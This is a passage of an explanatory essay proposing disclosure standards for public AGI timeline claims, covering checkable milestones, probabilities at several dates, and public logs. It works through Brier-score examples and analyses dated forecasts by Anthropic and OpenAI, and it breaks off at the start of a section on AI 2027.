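# Proposed disclosure standards for public AGI timeline claims

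## What a timeline claim leaves out and what the proposed standard would add

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as people can. A timeline claim is a public statement about when AGI, or some named AI capability, will or will not arrive. Heads of AI companies, campaigners, academics, investors and skeptics all make such claims. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that optimistic forecasts drive funding, attract talent and signal that regulation is urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or induce complacency.

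A typical timeline claim consists of a milestone and a year. A disclosure standard would be a norm or rule about what else the speaker must state. Together, the current proposals would require a milestone that other people can check, probabilities for several dates, and a dated record that the speaker cannot change without notice.

### What "AGI by 2027" leaves open

The claim "AGI by 2027" doesn't specify which systems would count as AGI, so a listener can't hold the speaker to it. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI, ranging from systems that can do "most economically valuable work" to systems that change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of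 labor.

Even when a timeline claim defines AGI, it can leave unclear what "arrive" means. The RAND report separates three stages: the system exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and its effects begin to show in productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right. In his blog post *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but he gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AI reaching that level.

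The year in a timeline claim is no clearer than the term "AGI". "By 2027" could mean before 2027 begins or before it ends, and for a date that close, the difference is most of the time the forecast covers. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, reads one forecast as giving a 10% chance of AGI during 2026, then says in a footnote that other forecasts might make it 2027. A larger ambiguity is what the year represents. It could be the date by which the speaker thinks AGI is as likely as not, the single most likely year, or an early date that they think is improbable but worth preparing for.

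A forecast year can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, explains in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed development, a late arrival of AGI would not count against those forecasts, but someone who had heard only the year could not know that.

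Someone then has to decide whether the predicted event has happened. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's attempt to grade Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. The grader marked three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and wrote down in advance what evidence would change each verdict. The grading is careful, but the verdicts still rest on one reader's interpretation of another person's essay, and Aschenbrenner is free to reject them.

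### Median, mode and mean

A timeline claim that names a single year usually summarizes a probability distribution over many years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes the two common ways to summarize it. The mode is the year in which the speaker thinks the milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median is the time by which the speaker thinks there is a 50% chance it will have arrived.

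The mode and median of an AGI forecast usually differ because most forecasters' distributions peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, the median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo puts the chance of arrival by the modal year at only 27%, so anyone who quotes "2028" as his forecast is giving a date by which he thinks such AI probably will not have arrived.

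Alexander's post is a similar case. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. For readers who find this too probabilistic, he adds a modal scenario in which AGI comes in 2031. A journalist could use "2027", "2031" or "2034" in a headline about the post and defend any of them from the text. Alexander wrote the post after what he calls a minor spat with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs.

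In casual use, people don't say which figure they mean. The forum post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* guesses that most people mean the median, because forecasting sites and surveys that define their metric tend to use it. A reader replied that he usually thinks in modes, and noted that this makes timelines look shorter. *AI 2027* was also imprecise about this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his co-authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely, then added that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

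The mean, which is what many people understand by an "expected" date, turns out to be unusable. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* gives the reason. Write T for the year of arrival. The mean weights each possible year by its probability, and it has to include the case in which AGI never comes:

$$E[T] = \sum_t t \cdot P(T = t) \; + \; \infty \cdot P(\text{never})$$

A speaker who puts any probability on AGI never arriving, even 1%, cannot report a mean arrival year. The mean is infinite if "never" is treated as an infinite arrival time, and undefined if "never" is treated as having no arrival time.

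One fix is to use the conditional mean, which averages arrival dates over only the outcomes in which AGI arrives. That figure exists, but it can mislead badly. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI never comes and a 10% chance that it comes in 2030 has a conditional mean of 2030, the same as someone who is sure it will come in 2030.

A speaker who thinks there is a small chance that AGI never arrives can still give a median date, but one who gives it only a 40% chance of ever arriving cannot. Every speaker, however doubtful, can give a cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone arrives by a given date. This seems the best technical reason for building a standard on probabilities at fixed dates and making summary years optional.

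### The three elements and the faults they address

1. **A checkable milestone.** The speaker names an event, writes down resolution criteria (conditions that let a third party decide whether it has happened by a given date), and says who the adjudicator is. The fault here is redefinition after the fact. Without criteria, a speaker whose date has passed can announce that AGI has arrived in some sense, or that listeners had the wrong sense in mind all along. Good criteria for AGI are hard to write, as forecasting sites and at least one commercial contract have found.

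2. **Probabilities at several dates.** The speaker gives cumulative probabilities for, say, three years spread over a decade or more. This addresses the false precision of the single year and the choice of which single year to advertise. Ord thinks that a good deal of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Those worried about risk stress that the world could change within a few years, while more conservative voices stress that ten or twenty years is likelier. Ord's own distribution supports both statements.

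3. **A log.** The speaker, or someone else, enters the exact words, the date and any conditions in a public record that the speaker cannot edit without leaving a trace. Later revisions go below the original. The fault is forgetting, which is not always deliberate.

The AI Futures Project ran into that last problem when it compiled a history of its own members' median dates for AGI. It had to assume that a year given alone meant the middle of that year, because nobody had recorded a more precise date. Its 2018 entry for Kokotajlo is 2070, based only on a 30% probability he once gave to human-machine parity by 2040, which the compilers read as "maybe" implying a median of about 2070. A claim made once on a conference stage leaves much less to work from than the records of these members, who regularly publish numbers.

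No organization has adopted these elements as one standard for public claims, and no single text contains them all. The proposals appear in forum posts, essays and a think-tank report, and most address a narrower problem. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* suggests that people should sometimes state which metric they are using, and mention any non-negligible chance that AGI never comes. Colbourn wants the 10% date to replace the median as the headline, arguing that a risk to everyone alive calls for action well before it becomes likely. Ord wants people to hold and express broad distributions. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard provides a public record with conditions for changing a verdict. Other proposals are requests to one speaker, such as researcher Ryan Greenblatt's request to Anthropic about its forecast.

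The elements depend on one another. A probability, such as 40% by 2030, is close to useless without a milestone, as the replies to Colbourn's post show. A commenter objected that the forecasts behind the 10% figure concern a short list of tests, none of which implies a system able to improve itself or endanger anyone. Colbourn answered that a single system able to pass all of them would be general enough for AI research. They exchanged several replies without agreeing on which event the 10% referred to.

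Even a probability for a good milestone doesn't show how much weight the forecaster gave to other people's views. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster says his stated probabilities differ slightly from his full view, which would give weight to what others believe. He leaves most of that weight out so that forecasters don't copy one another. The policy is sensible, but a reader who averages several experts' numbers would want to know who follows it. Forecasters could disclose this in one line of a log entry.

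### What the RAND report recommends

The RAND report of April 2026 comes closest to an institutional statement of the case. Large language models drafted most of its prose under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it. In the report, Sarma and colleagues review expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. They treat the general shift toward earlier dates as a real signal but rate specific timeline predictions as low in robustness.

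Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters should continue making predictions but "be explicit about what is being predicted", and should track several capabilities instead of one threshold. They are responding to an objection from some AI researchers that asking when AGI will arrive is the wrong question, because abilities grow unevenly. A system may write code at expert level and fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains.

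Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to build track records on questions that will resolve soon. AGI is a one-time event, so nobody has a record of predicting it. The report recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard question formats and resolution criteria, and with accuracy tracked separately for machine learning researchers, expert generalist forecasters and prediction markets. Forecasters with better records could then be given more weight on distant questions. Sarma and colleagues admit that how to do this weighting is an open problem, since someone who forecasts next year's test scores well may still forecast AGI badly.

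The other main recommendation is validation that does not depend on the AI companies. The firms that invest most are often the ones that make the most aggressive timeline claims, so the spending and the claims prop each other up and neither is independent evidence for the other. The report also recounts how OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians learned only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results. Against this background the report asks for:

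- independent replication of influential forecasting models, with tests of how far the output moves when the assumptions do;
- "red-team" exercises, in which reviewers set out to break a forecast;
- systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes;
- forecasting institutions "independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting", with homes in universities, civil society, government and international partnerships.

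Companies would still have a role, because they hold the best data on how much of their own research AI now does. The report recommends that they track this in standard formats they could later share with regulators or trusted evaluators.

Most of this concerns forecasting as a profession. It covers much of the milestone and scoring elements for people who enter tournaments or build models, but it sets no requirements for a chief executive who names a year in an interview. Its advice that planners prepare for a range of plausible scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities seems to conflict with the second element, but the two are mostly compatible. A planner who wants a range can get one from three rough probabilities spread over ten years, but not from "AGI by 2027".

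### A worked example

Suppose a speaker names a checkable milestone and gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2030 and 65% by the end of 2035. The remaining 35% covers later dates and "never".

A campaigner who follows Colbourn's advice would lead with 2027, the 10% date. A reporter who asks for the median has to interpolate. The probability rises by 25 points between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. If it rises evenly, by 5 points a year, it reaches 50% at the end of 2032. "AGI could be here by 2027" and "AGI expected around 2032" are therefore both fair headlines for the same belief. Readers can't work out the mode from the three numbers, because they don't show how the probability is spread within each interval.

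Suppose the milestone arrives in 2029. The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone has arrived by the date and 0 if it has not. Lower scores are better. The table compares this speaker with a more confident one who gave 90%, 95% and 95%.

| Arrival by end of | Outcome | First speaker | Score | Confident speaker | Score |
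|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 1 | 40% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2035 | 1 | 65% | 0.1225 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Mean | | | 0.164 | | 0.272 |

The confident speaker was nearly perfect on two of the three dates but still scored worse, because squaring the errors gives a large miss much more weight. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the confident speaker.

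The Brier score also gives speakers no reason to exaggerate. A person who believes an event has a 40% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.24. If the same person says 90% to sound decisive, the expected score rises to 0.49, which is worse.

All three rows of the table come from one event, so they should not be read as three separate tests. A milestone that has arrived by 2027 has also arrived by 2030 and 2035, so only four patterns of outcome are possible, compared with eight for three unrelated yes-or-no questions. Had the milestone come two years earlier, in 2027, the confident speaker would have averaged 0.005 and the first speaker 0.431, reversing their ranking. One arrival is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Judging forecasting skill takes many milestones, which is why the RAND report's short-range questions matter for a standard that aims to score people as well as record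 their claims.

The bare claim is worse than either forecast because it can't be scored. If AGI doesn't arrive in time, a speaker who meant that "AGI by 2027" was certain scores 1, the worst possible score, while one who meant a 10% chance worth taking seriously scores 0.01. Because the claim doesn't state a probability, the speaker can choose between these readings after 2027.

### Strategic vagueness and honest uncertainty

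Some speakers may keep a claim vague because they benefit from being able to choose its meaning later, a practice called strategic vagueness. A company head who says AGI is close can attract investors now and explain afterwards that the word meant something more modest. A campaigner can create urgency in the same way. A skeptic who says AGI is nowhere near, without saying what would count as AGI, is equally hard to prove wrong.

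Many timeline claims are imprecise without any such motive. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. "Inside the cloud" is a useful idea while hikers are planning their route and packing ropes, but the mist thickens so gradually as they climb that they cannot say at what step they entered. He adds that the concept of AGI loses its usefulness as one gets close, and that it is already a bit misty. A speaker who says "around 2030, depending what you mean" may be accurately reflecting the vagueness of the concept.

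Numbers can also mislead by being too precise. The forum post *what would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?* recommends against probability distributions more precise than seems justified. Its example is a modeler who wavers between 40 and 50 for a median and can find no good reason to prefer either. A disclosure standard that forced this person to pick one figure would produce false precision. Accepting a range would avoid this. A log can record "40% to 50% by 2030", and a scorer can grade both ends, which gives squared errors of 0.36 and 0.25 if the milestone is reached by then.

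A forecast can be a clear claim even when the date is uncertain. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and a very wide 80% interval, from three years to 100 years, but readers can see what he thinks. His milestone, which he calls loosely defined, is less clear. It is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. An adjudicator would need an agreed measure of progress before ruling on whether the second condition had been met.

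Motives are hard to observe, but some behavior is more likely under one explanation than the other.

Wording that changes with the audience is some reason for suspicion, but less than it seems. The speaker in the worked example could tell a safety conference "possibly 2027" and an economics seminar "probably the early 2030s" without contradiction. Suspicion is more justified when the wording changes to suit the speaker's interests, for instance when investors always hear the near date and regulators the far one, and when the speaker never gives either audience the full set of probabilities.

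Refusal to clarify when asked is probably better evidence. Three probabilities and a sentence about the milestone take a few minutes to write, and a speaker who is uncertain can give middling probabilities. A speaker may have innocent reasons to decline, such as legal advice or confidential plans, but can state those reasons. Silence after one question is weak evidence, but it becomes stronger if the speaker keeps naming the year and repeatedly declines to clarify.

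The third sign is a date that changes without comment. A log is especially important here, because without one nobody can show that the date changed. Forecasters who pay attention to evidence will sometimes change their dates, but they should acknowledge it when they do. In February 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his median for AGI was now 2028, up from the 2027 he had held since 2022, and named the argument that had persuaded him. The AI Futures Project lists that statement with his earlier and later revisions, so readers can see his past dates as well as his current one.

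## Dated statements by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put dates on milestones close to AGI. Anthropic gave its date in March 2025, in reply to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan, and that date is now close. OpenAI gave two dates in October 2025 and announced in September 2026 that it had met the earlier one. Neither company gave a probability with its dates, so outsiders have had to guess how confident the companies were.

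### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In its submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) used the term "powerful AI" rather than AGI. It said such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use every interface open to a person doing digital work. The system could reason through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Anthropic's shorthand for such a system was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

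The shorthand comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the essay's definition is more demanding. Amodei repeated that definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, with two conditions missing from the submission's list. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, and the model would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A single system that was slow and expensive to run could meet all four items on the list and still fall well short of the essay's definition.

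Anthropic's wording about the date varies too. In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take "much longer". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* described this as effectively admitting that he had no clear timeline. In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement with a near date and an outer limit of 2030. The submission followed on 6 March, and Anthropic's blog post announcing it made a stronger forecast than the submission itself.

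Ryan Greenblatt compared several of these wordings in November 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The table uses his rough readings of "could", "will" and "we expect". The other probabilities are what an ordinary reader might take the words to mean.

| Source | Wording | Probability it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | "as early as 2026", or "much longer" | Some chance by the end of 2026, nothing definite after that |
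| Paris statement, February 2025 | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps 20% to 50% by the end of 2027 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | "almost certainly no later than 2030" | 90% or more by the end of 2030 |
| Submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Somewhat over 25% |
| Submission, March 2025 | "will be built during this Administration" | About 80% by January 2029 |
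| Blog post, March 2025 | "we expect", for "late 2026 or early 2027" | Over 50% by early 2027 |

Most of these statements are consistent with each other. Someone who gave powerful AI a 30% chance by mid-2027, 80% by January 2029 and 95% by the end of 2030 could have written all of them except the last, the blog post. The post also ends the window in early 2027, whereas the submission includes all of that year. The post credits its forecast to Amodei's essay ("As our CEO Dario Amodei writes"), but the essay makes a much weaker claim.

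Reporters used different versions of Anthropic's statement. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quoted the "we expect" sentence, while eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House* said that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as 2026". Both accurately reported Anthropic's position. The difference matters for scoring because, if powerful AI has not arrived by the deadline, a 25% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.06 and a 50% forecast gets 0.25.

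### Greenblatt's operationalization

Greenblatt set out to restate the forecast so that events could prove it right or wrong. He started from the essay's definition, because it was the fullest, and asked what a system like that would be able to automate. He arrived at three tests:

- **AI research and development.** AI could advance the field with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would.
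- **Other scientific research.** In most relevant fields, AI could do virtually all the remote work of any given company or laboratory, though not of all of them at once.
- **White-collar work.** AI could do the vast majority of jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt guessed that there would be enough computing power to cover more than a quarter of such work in the United States.

Greenblatt would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. He thought "early 2027" most naturally meant the first four months of the year, but allowed six to be charitable. Under the submission's wording, the deadline would be the end of December. His rule doesn't settle a mixed result, such as AI that can automate its own development but not most office work, though he treated automated AI research as the minimum that Anthropic had predicted.

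Another problem with that test is that the public might learn the result later than employees of AI companies, who could probably tell quite easily whether AI had taken over their research. This delay is possible because Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would exist, not that anyone would release it. Greenblatt still expected strong public evidence to follow fairly soon.

Since Anthropic's language ranged from "could" to "we expect", he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%. A miss would then be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgment, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time. He still thought it very important that people who had made the prediction admit the miss and revise their views.

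Greenblatt's own figure was 6%, although he thought powerful AI more likely than not within ten years. His main evidence was a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. Extending the trend, he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time and 3-hour tasks about 80% of the time. Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks, so he guessed that the equivalent lengths there were about half as long. He also doubted that automated engineering would lead straight to powerful AI. Engineers who worked ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, and powerful AI could take another one to four years after engineering was automated.

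The counterargument he took most seriously was that AI had gone from nearly useless to fairly good at independent software work in about 18 months, so it might cover the remaining distance in another 18. He agreed that the METR trend was young and that nobody should rely on it too heavily, so he kept a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

### The milestones for 2026

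A forecast for early 2027 is more useful if people can tell by mid-2026 whether it is on course. Greenblatt knew of no Anthropic predictions for early 2026 beyond Amodei's remarks about code, so he built a schedule on the company's behalf. He started from the scenario *AI 2027*, which reaches a comparable level of AI in September 2027, six months after the March 2027 date he set for Anthropic's forecast. He also judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. Anthropic's forecast therefore required 27 months of the scenario's progress in 17 months, or about 60% of the time.

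| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point: 1.5-hour engineering tasks, half the time |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks of many months, and 90% of tasks of a few weeks |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
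| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

The forecast's schedule goes from 1.5 hours to two working weeks (80 hours) in eight months, which takes almost six doublings, or one every six weeks. On METR's longer-run trend, a doubling took about seven months. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the schedule's March row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks of nearly a day.

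The public evidence on how 2026 went is patchy. In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months before. The 80% in the March row is for engineering alone, and Amodei's much lower figure probably measures something else. If a tenfold engineering speed-up makes overall progress 70% faster, and the relation follows a power law, then a 1.8-fold engineering speed-up makes overall progress about 15% faster. If Amodei meant overall progress, his figure was consistent with the March milestone.

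By September the schedule was well ahead of what companies were reporting. OpenAI announced that month that it had a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That falls between the schedule's requirements for March and June. The comparison is rough because OpenAI is a different company and its announcement concerns research tasks rather than a random sample of engineering work. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, is also 13 months later than the schedule's date for automating AI research.

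On this evidence, AI progressed faster in 2026 than Greenblatt expected and more slowly than Anthropic's forecast seemed to require. He had written in advance that such a year would mean AI progress was speeding up earlier than he had thought, and that he should shorten his own timelines. He thought Anthropic should probably move its timelines later. The forecast remains open until July 2027. Even if 2026 had matched the schedule through June, he would have raised his 6% estimate only to about 15%.

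### What Anthropic has said since

Amodei has not withdrawn the forecast, but he has not restated it in the same form either. In the January 2026 essay he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few. He introduced the estimate with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", which appeared in October 2024. One to two years from that date ends by October 2026, but one to two years from January 2026 ends by January 2028. A log entry would therefore need to give calendar dates.

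Amodei came closest to what Greenblatt had asked for in his interview with Patel a few weeks later. He gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. These are cumulative probabilities at two dates, which is most of the second element of the proposed standard. The 50/50 estimate implies a median between early 2028 and early 2029, at least half a year after Greenblatt's cut-off.

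However, Amodei's ten-year figure changed during the conversation, from 90% early on to "99%, 95%" later. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the Paris statement, because a milestone can't be more likely to arrive by 2030 than by 2036. If the chance by 2036 is 90%, either "almost certainly no later than 2030" was overstated or Amodei had become less sure.

When Patel reminded him of the company's late-2026 or early-2027 forecast, Amodei answered that he had said powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", that this was a hunch, and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. He remembered his essay as firmer than it was, and the blog post had also overstated it. The original was so loose that almost any later statement is compatible with it, so it is hard to say that the date changed without comment. But anyone who relied on "we expect" in March 2025 would want to know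 that the chief executive now doesn't reach even odds until 2028 or later.

Amodei also made shorter-term predictions of the kind Greenblatt wanted. He expected AI to do software engineering end to end within one or two years, and saw a good chance that models would learn on the job as employees do in the same period. He found it hard to imagine that the industry's revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. The revenue prediction needs the least interpretation because it can be checked against company accounts.

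Amodei seemed to think there would be little need for anyone to decide whether powerful AI had arrived. "Everyone in this room would know it," he told Patel, and he said everyone in Washington would too. That may be right if the whole description comes true at once, but parts of it may come true years apart. The essay's examples of what powerful AI could do include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were already beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

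### The forecast about 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The prediction was short-range and included a number, as reformers ask. The six months ended in September 2025, and people still disagree about whether the first part came true.

Greenblatt concluded in November 2025 that it had not happened, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. He thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed to the company's shared codebase, and a larger share if single-use scripts were included. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei said, "That happened, at least at some places," referring to Anthropic itself and many of the people using its models.

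Each of them may be right about a different claim. Amodei did not specify in his sentence whether throwaway scripts counted or whose code he meant, and 90% of Anthropic's code is far less than 90% of the world's. The timing is also unclear, because Greenblatt was writing two months after the deadline, while Amodei, speaking five months after it, did not say when the threshold was crossed. Amodei also dated his prediction to "eight or nine months ago", when it was eleven months old. Counted from his date, the six months would have ended around November or December rather than in September.

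A single sentence could have prevented most of this, such as "In September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines added to Anthropic's main code repositories, by the company's own count." Outsiders would still have had to trust the count, but everyone would have known what was being counted. Without such a sentence, anyone who grades the forecast, including the keeper of a public ledger, first has to decide what it means.

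Greenblatt and Amodei agree that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's employees reported being only 20–40% faster even though AI was writing much of their code. Amodei called the measure "a very weak criterion" and complained that people thought he had predicted companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a series of stages: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, then all of today's tasks, and only later does demand for engineers fall by 90%. He would have avoided much of the misunderstanding by setting out these stages in March 2025 with a date for each.

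### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI gave its dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the 2028 milestone as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously.

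OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the dates "internal goals". He said the company used them for planning and was taking the "somewhat unusual step" of sharing them, and that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Retellings omitted much of this caution. The headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* replaced "plausible" with "will".

A forecast states what a company believes will happen, so repeated misses show poor judgment. But a company can sensibly set a goal it thinks it has a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious target focuses effort, and missing that goal need not mean the company was mistaken about anything. The company can also make a goal more likely to be met by assigning people and computers to it, or by choosing a convenient definition of success. Redwood Research noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how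 far its dates were predictions and how far they were ambitions. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by stating a probability, such as "Our goal is March 2028, and we think we have a 40% chance of meeting it."

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's October sentence contains no such definition. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". It quoted one showing that, as of mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

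That figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its AI agents. It doesn't measure how much of that work was good or how many researchers the agents could replace. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also pointed out this limit. People still decide what needs doing, and the agents do bounded pieces of it. A company could raise the ratio by running more agents on less useful tasks.

The sharpest criticism came from Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), which pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also noted that the claim covers only well-defined tasks that last days rather than months, with a human steering. These limits are fair for an intern, and OpenAI may well have met any reasonable version of the goal, but nobody outside the company can confirm that from a workload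 ratio.

OpenAI could easily have stated a better test in October 2025. It could have promised to give the system, say, 100 research tasks drawn at random from those that take its staff two to five days, and to have researchers judge the results, without knowing which came from AI, against a success rate fixed in advance. An outside evaluator could have checked the sample. OpenAI still has time to set such a test for the March 2028 goal, which will be harder to judge because "legitimate" could mean anything from publishing one sound paper to running a laboratory. In September OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward that goal.

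### Do the dates follow the money?

Critics of AI companies often suspect that timelines serve fundraising. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressures", and the need to stay ahead in the AI race. He describes "deep hype" as a long-running form of overpromising whose claims are nearly impossible to verify in the present, so investment and attention continue without the disappointment that usually ends a hype cycle.

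He supports the claim about funding cycles with a list of predictions. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Altman spoke in September 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", Amodei wrote the next month that AGI might come as early as 2026, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, named 2030 in June 2025. Because these are different people talking about different milestones, the list shows that predictions vary but not that anyone's date moved when a funding round was near. To test the charge, someone would have to compare each speaker's predictions over several years with the dates of the company's funding rounds.

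The most suggestive case is OpenAI's livestream, which took place on the day the company completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation. The conversion freed it from some limits of its nonprofit charter and opened new ways to raise capital. But a company might naturally present its research plans on the day it changes its structure, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI published the dates to attract investors. If Pachocki was right that OpenAI already used the dates internally, the company did not invent them for investors, although it did choose when to publish them.

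In its submission to the government, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. An early date for powerful AI strengthens the case for each request, and some of the requests would help Anthropic's business. But a company that sincerely expected powerful AI by 2027 would ask for much the same things, so the requests are little help in judging whether Anthropic was sincere.

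A company's spending is better evidence of its expectations. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's spending plans were cautious compared with those of the largest technology companies. Patel pressed Amodei on why he wasn't buying far more computing power if he believed his dates. Amodei replied that data centers take a year or two to build, so he has to commit before he knows the demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If he bought enough computing power for that and revenue came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He was also less sure how soon revenue would follow powerful AI than when powerful AI would arrive.

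This is a reasonable answer from someone who thinks powerful AI could arrive at any of a wide range of dates, because buying too much would destroy the company, while buying too little would only slow its growth. It is less reasonable from someone who simply expects powerful AI by early 2027. Anthropic's spending therefore fits the 50/50 hunch from the interview better than the blog post's "we expect". This suggests that the post overstated Anthropic's confidence, though not necessarily that Anthropic chose the date for investors.

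The charge of deep hype also fits these companies' dated statements less well than it fits vaguer talk. Leaving out a date is safer for the speaker because nobody can check the promise, yet Anthropic chose a date only two years away. Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance but still thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making it. As far as he knew in November 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official AGI timeline, and so the only one whose timeline he could critique this way. If critics treat every dated forecast as marketing, companies can avoid the criticism by not giving dates.

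## AI 2027: a forecast with published probabilities that was reported as one year

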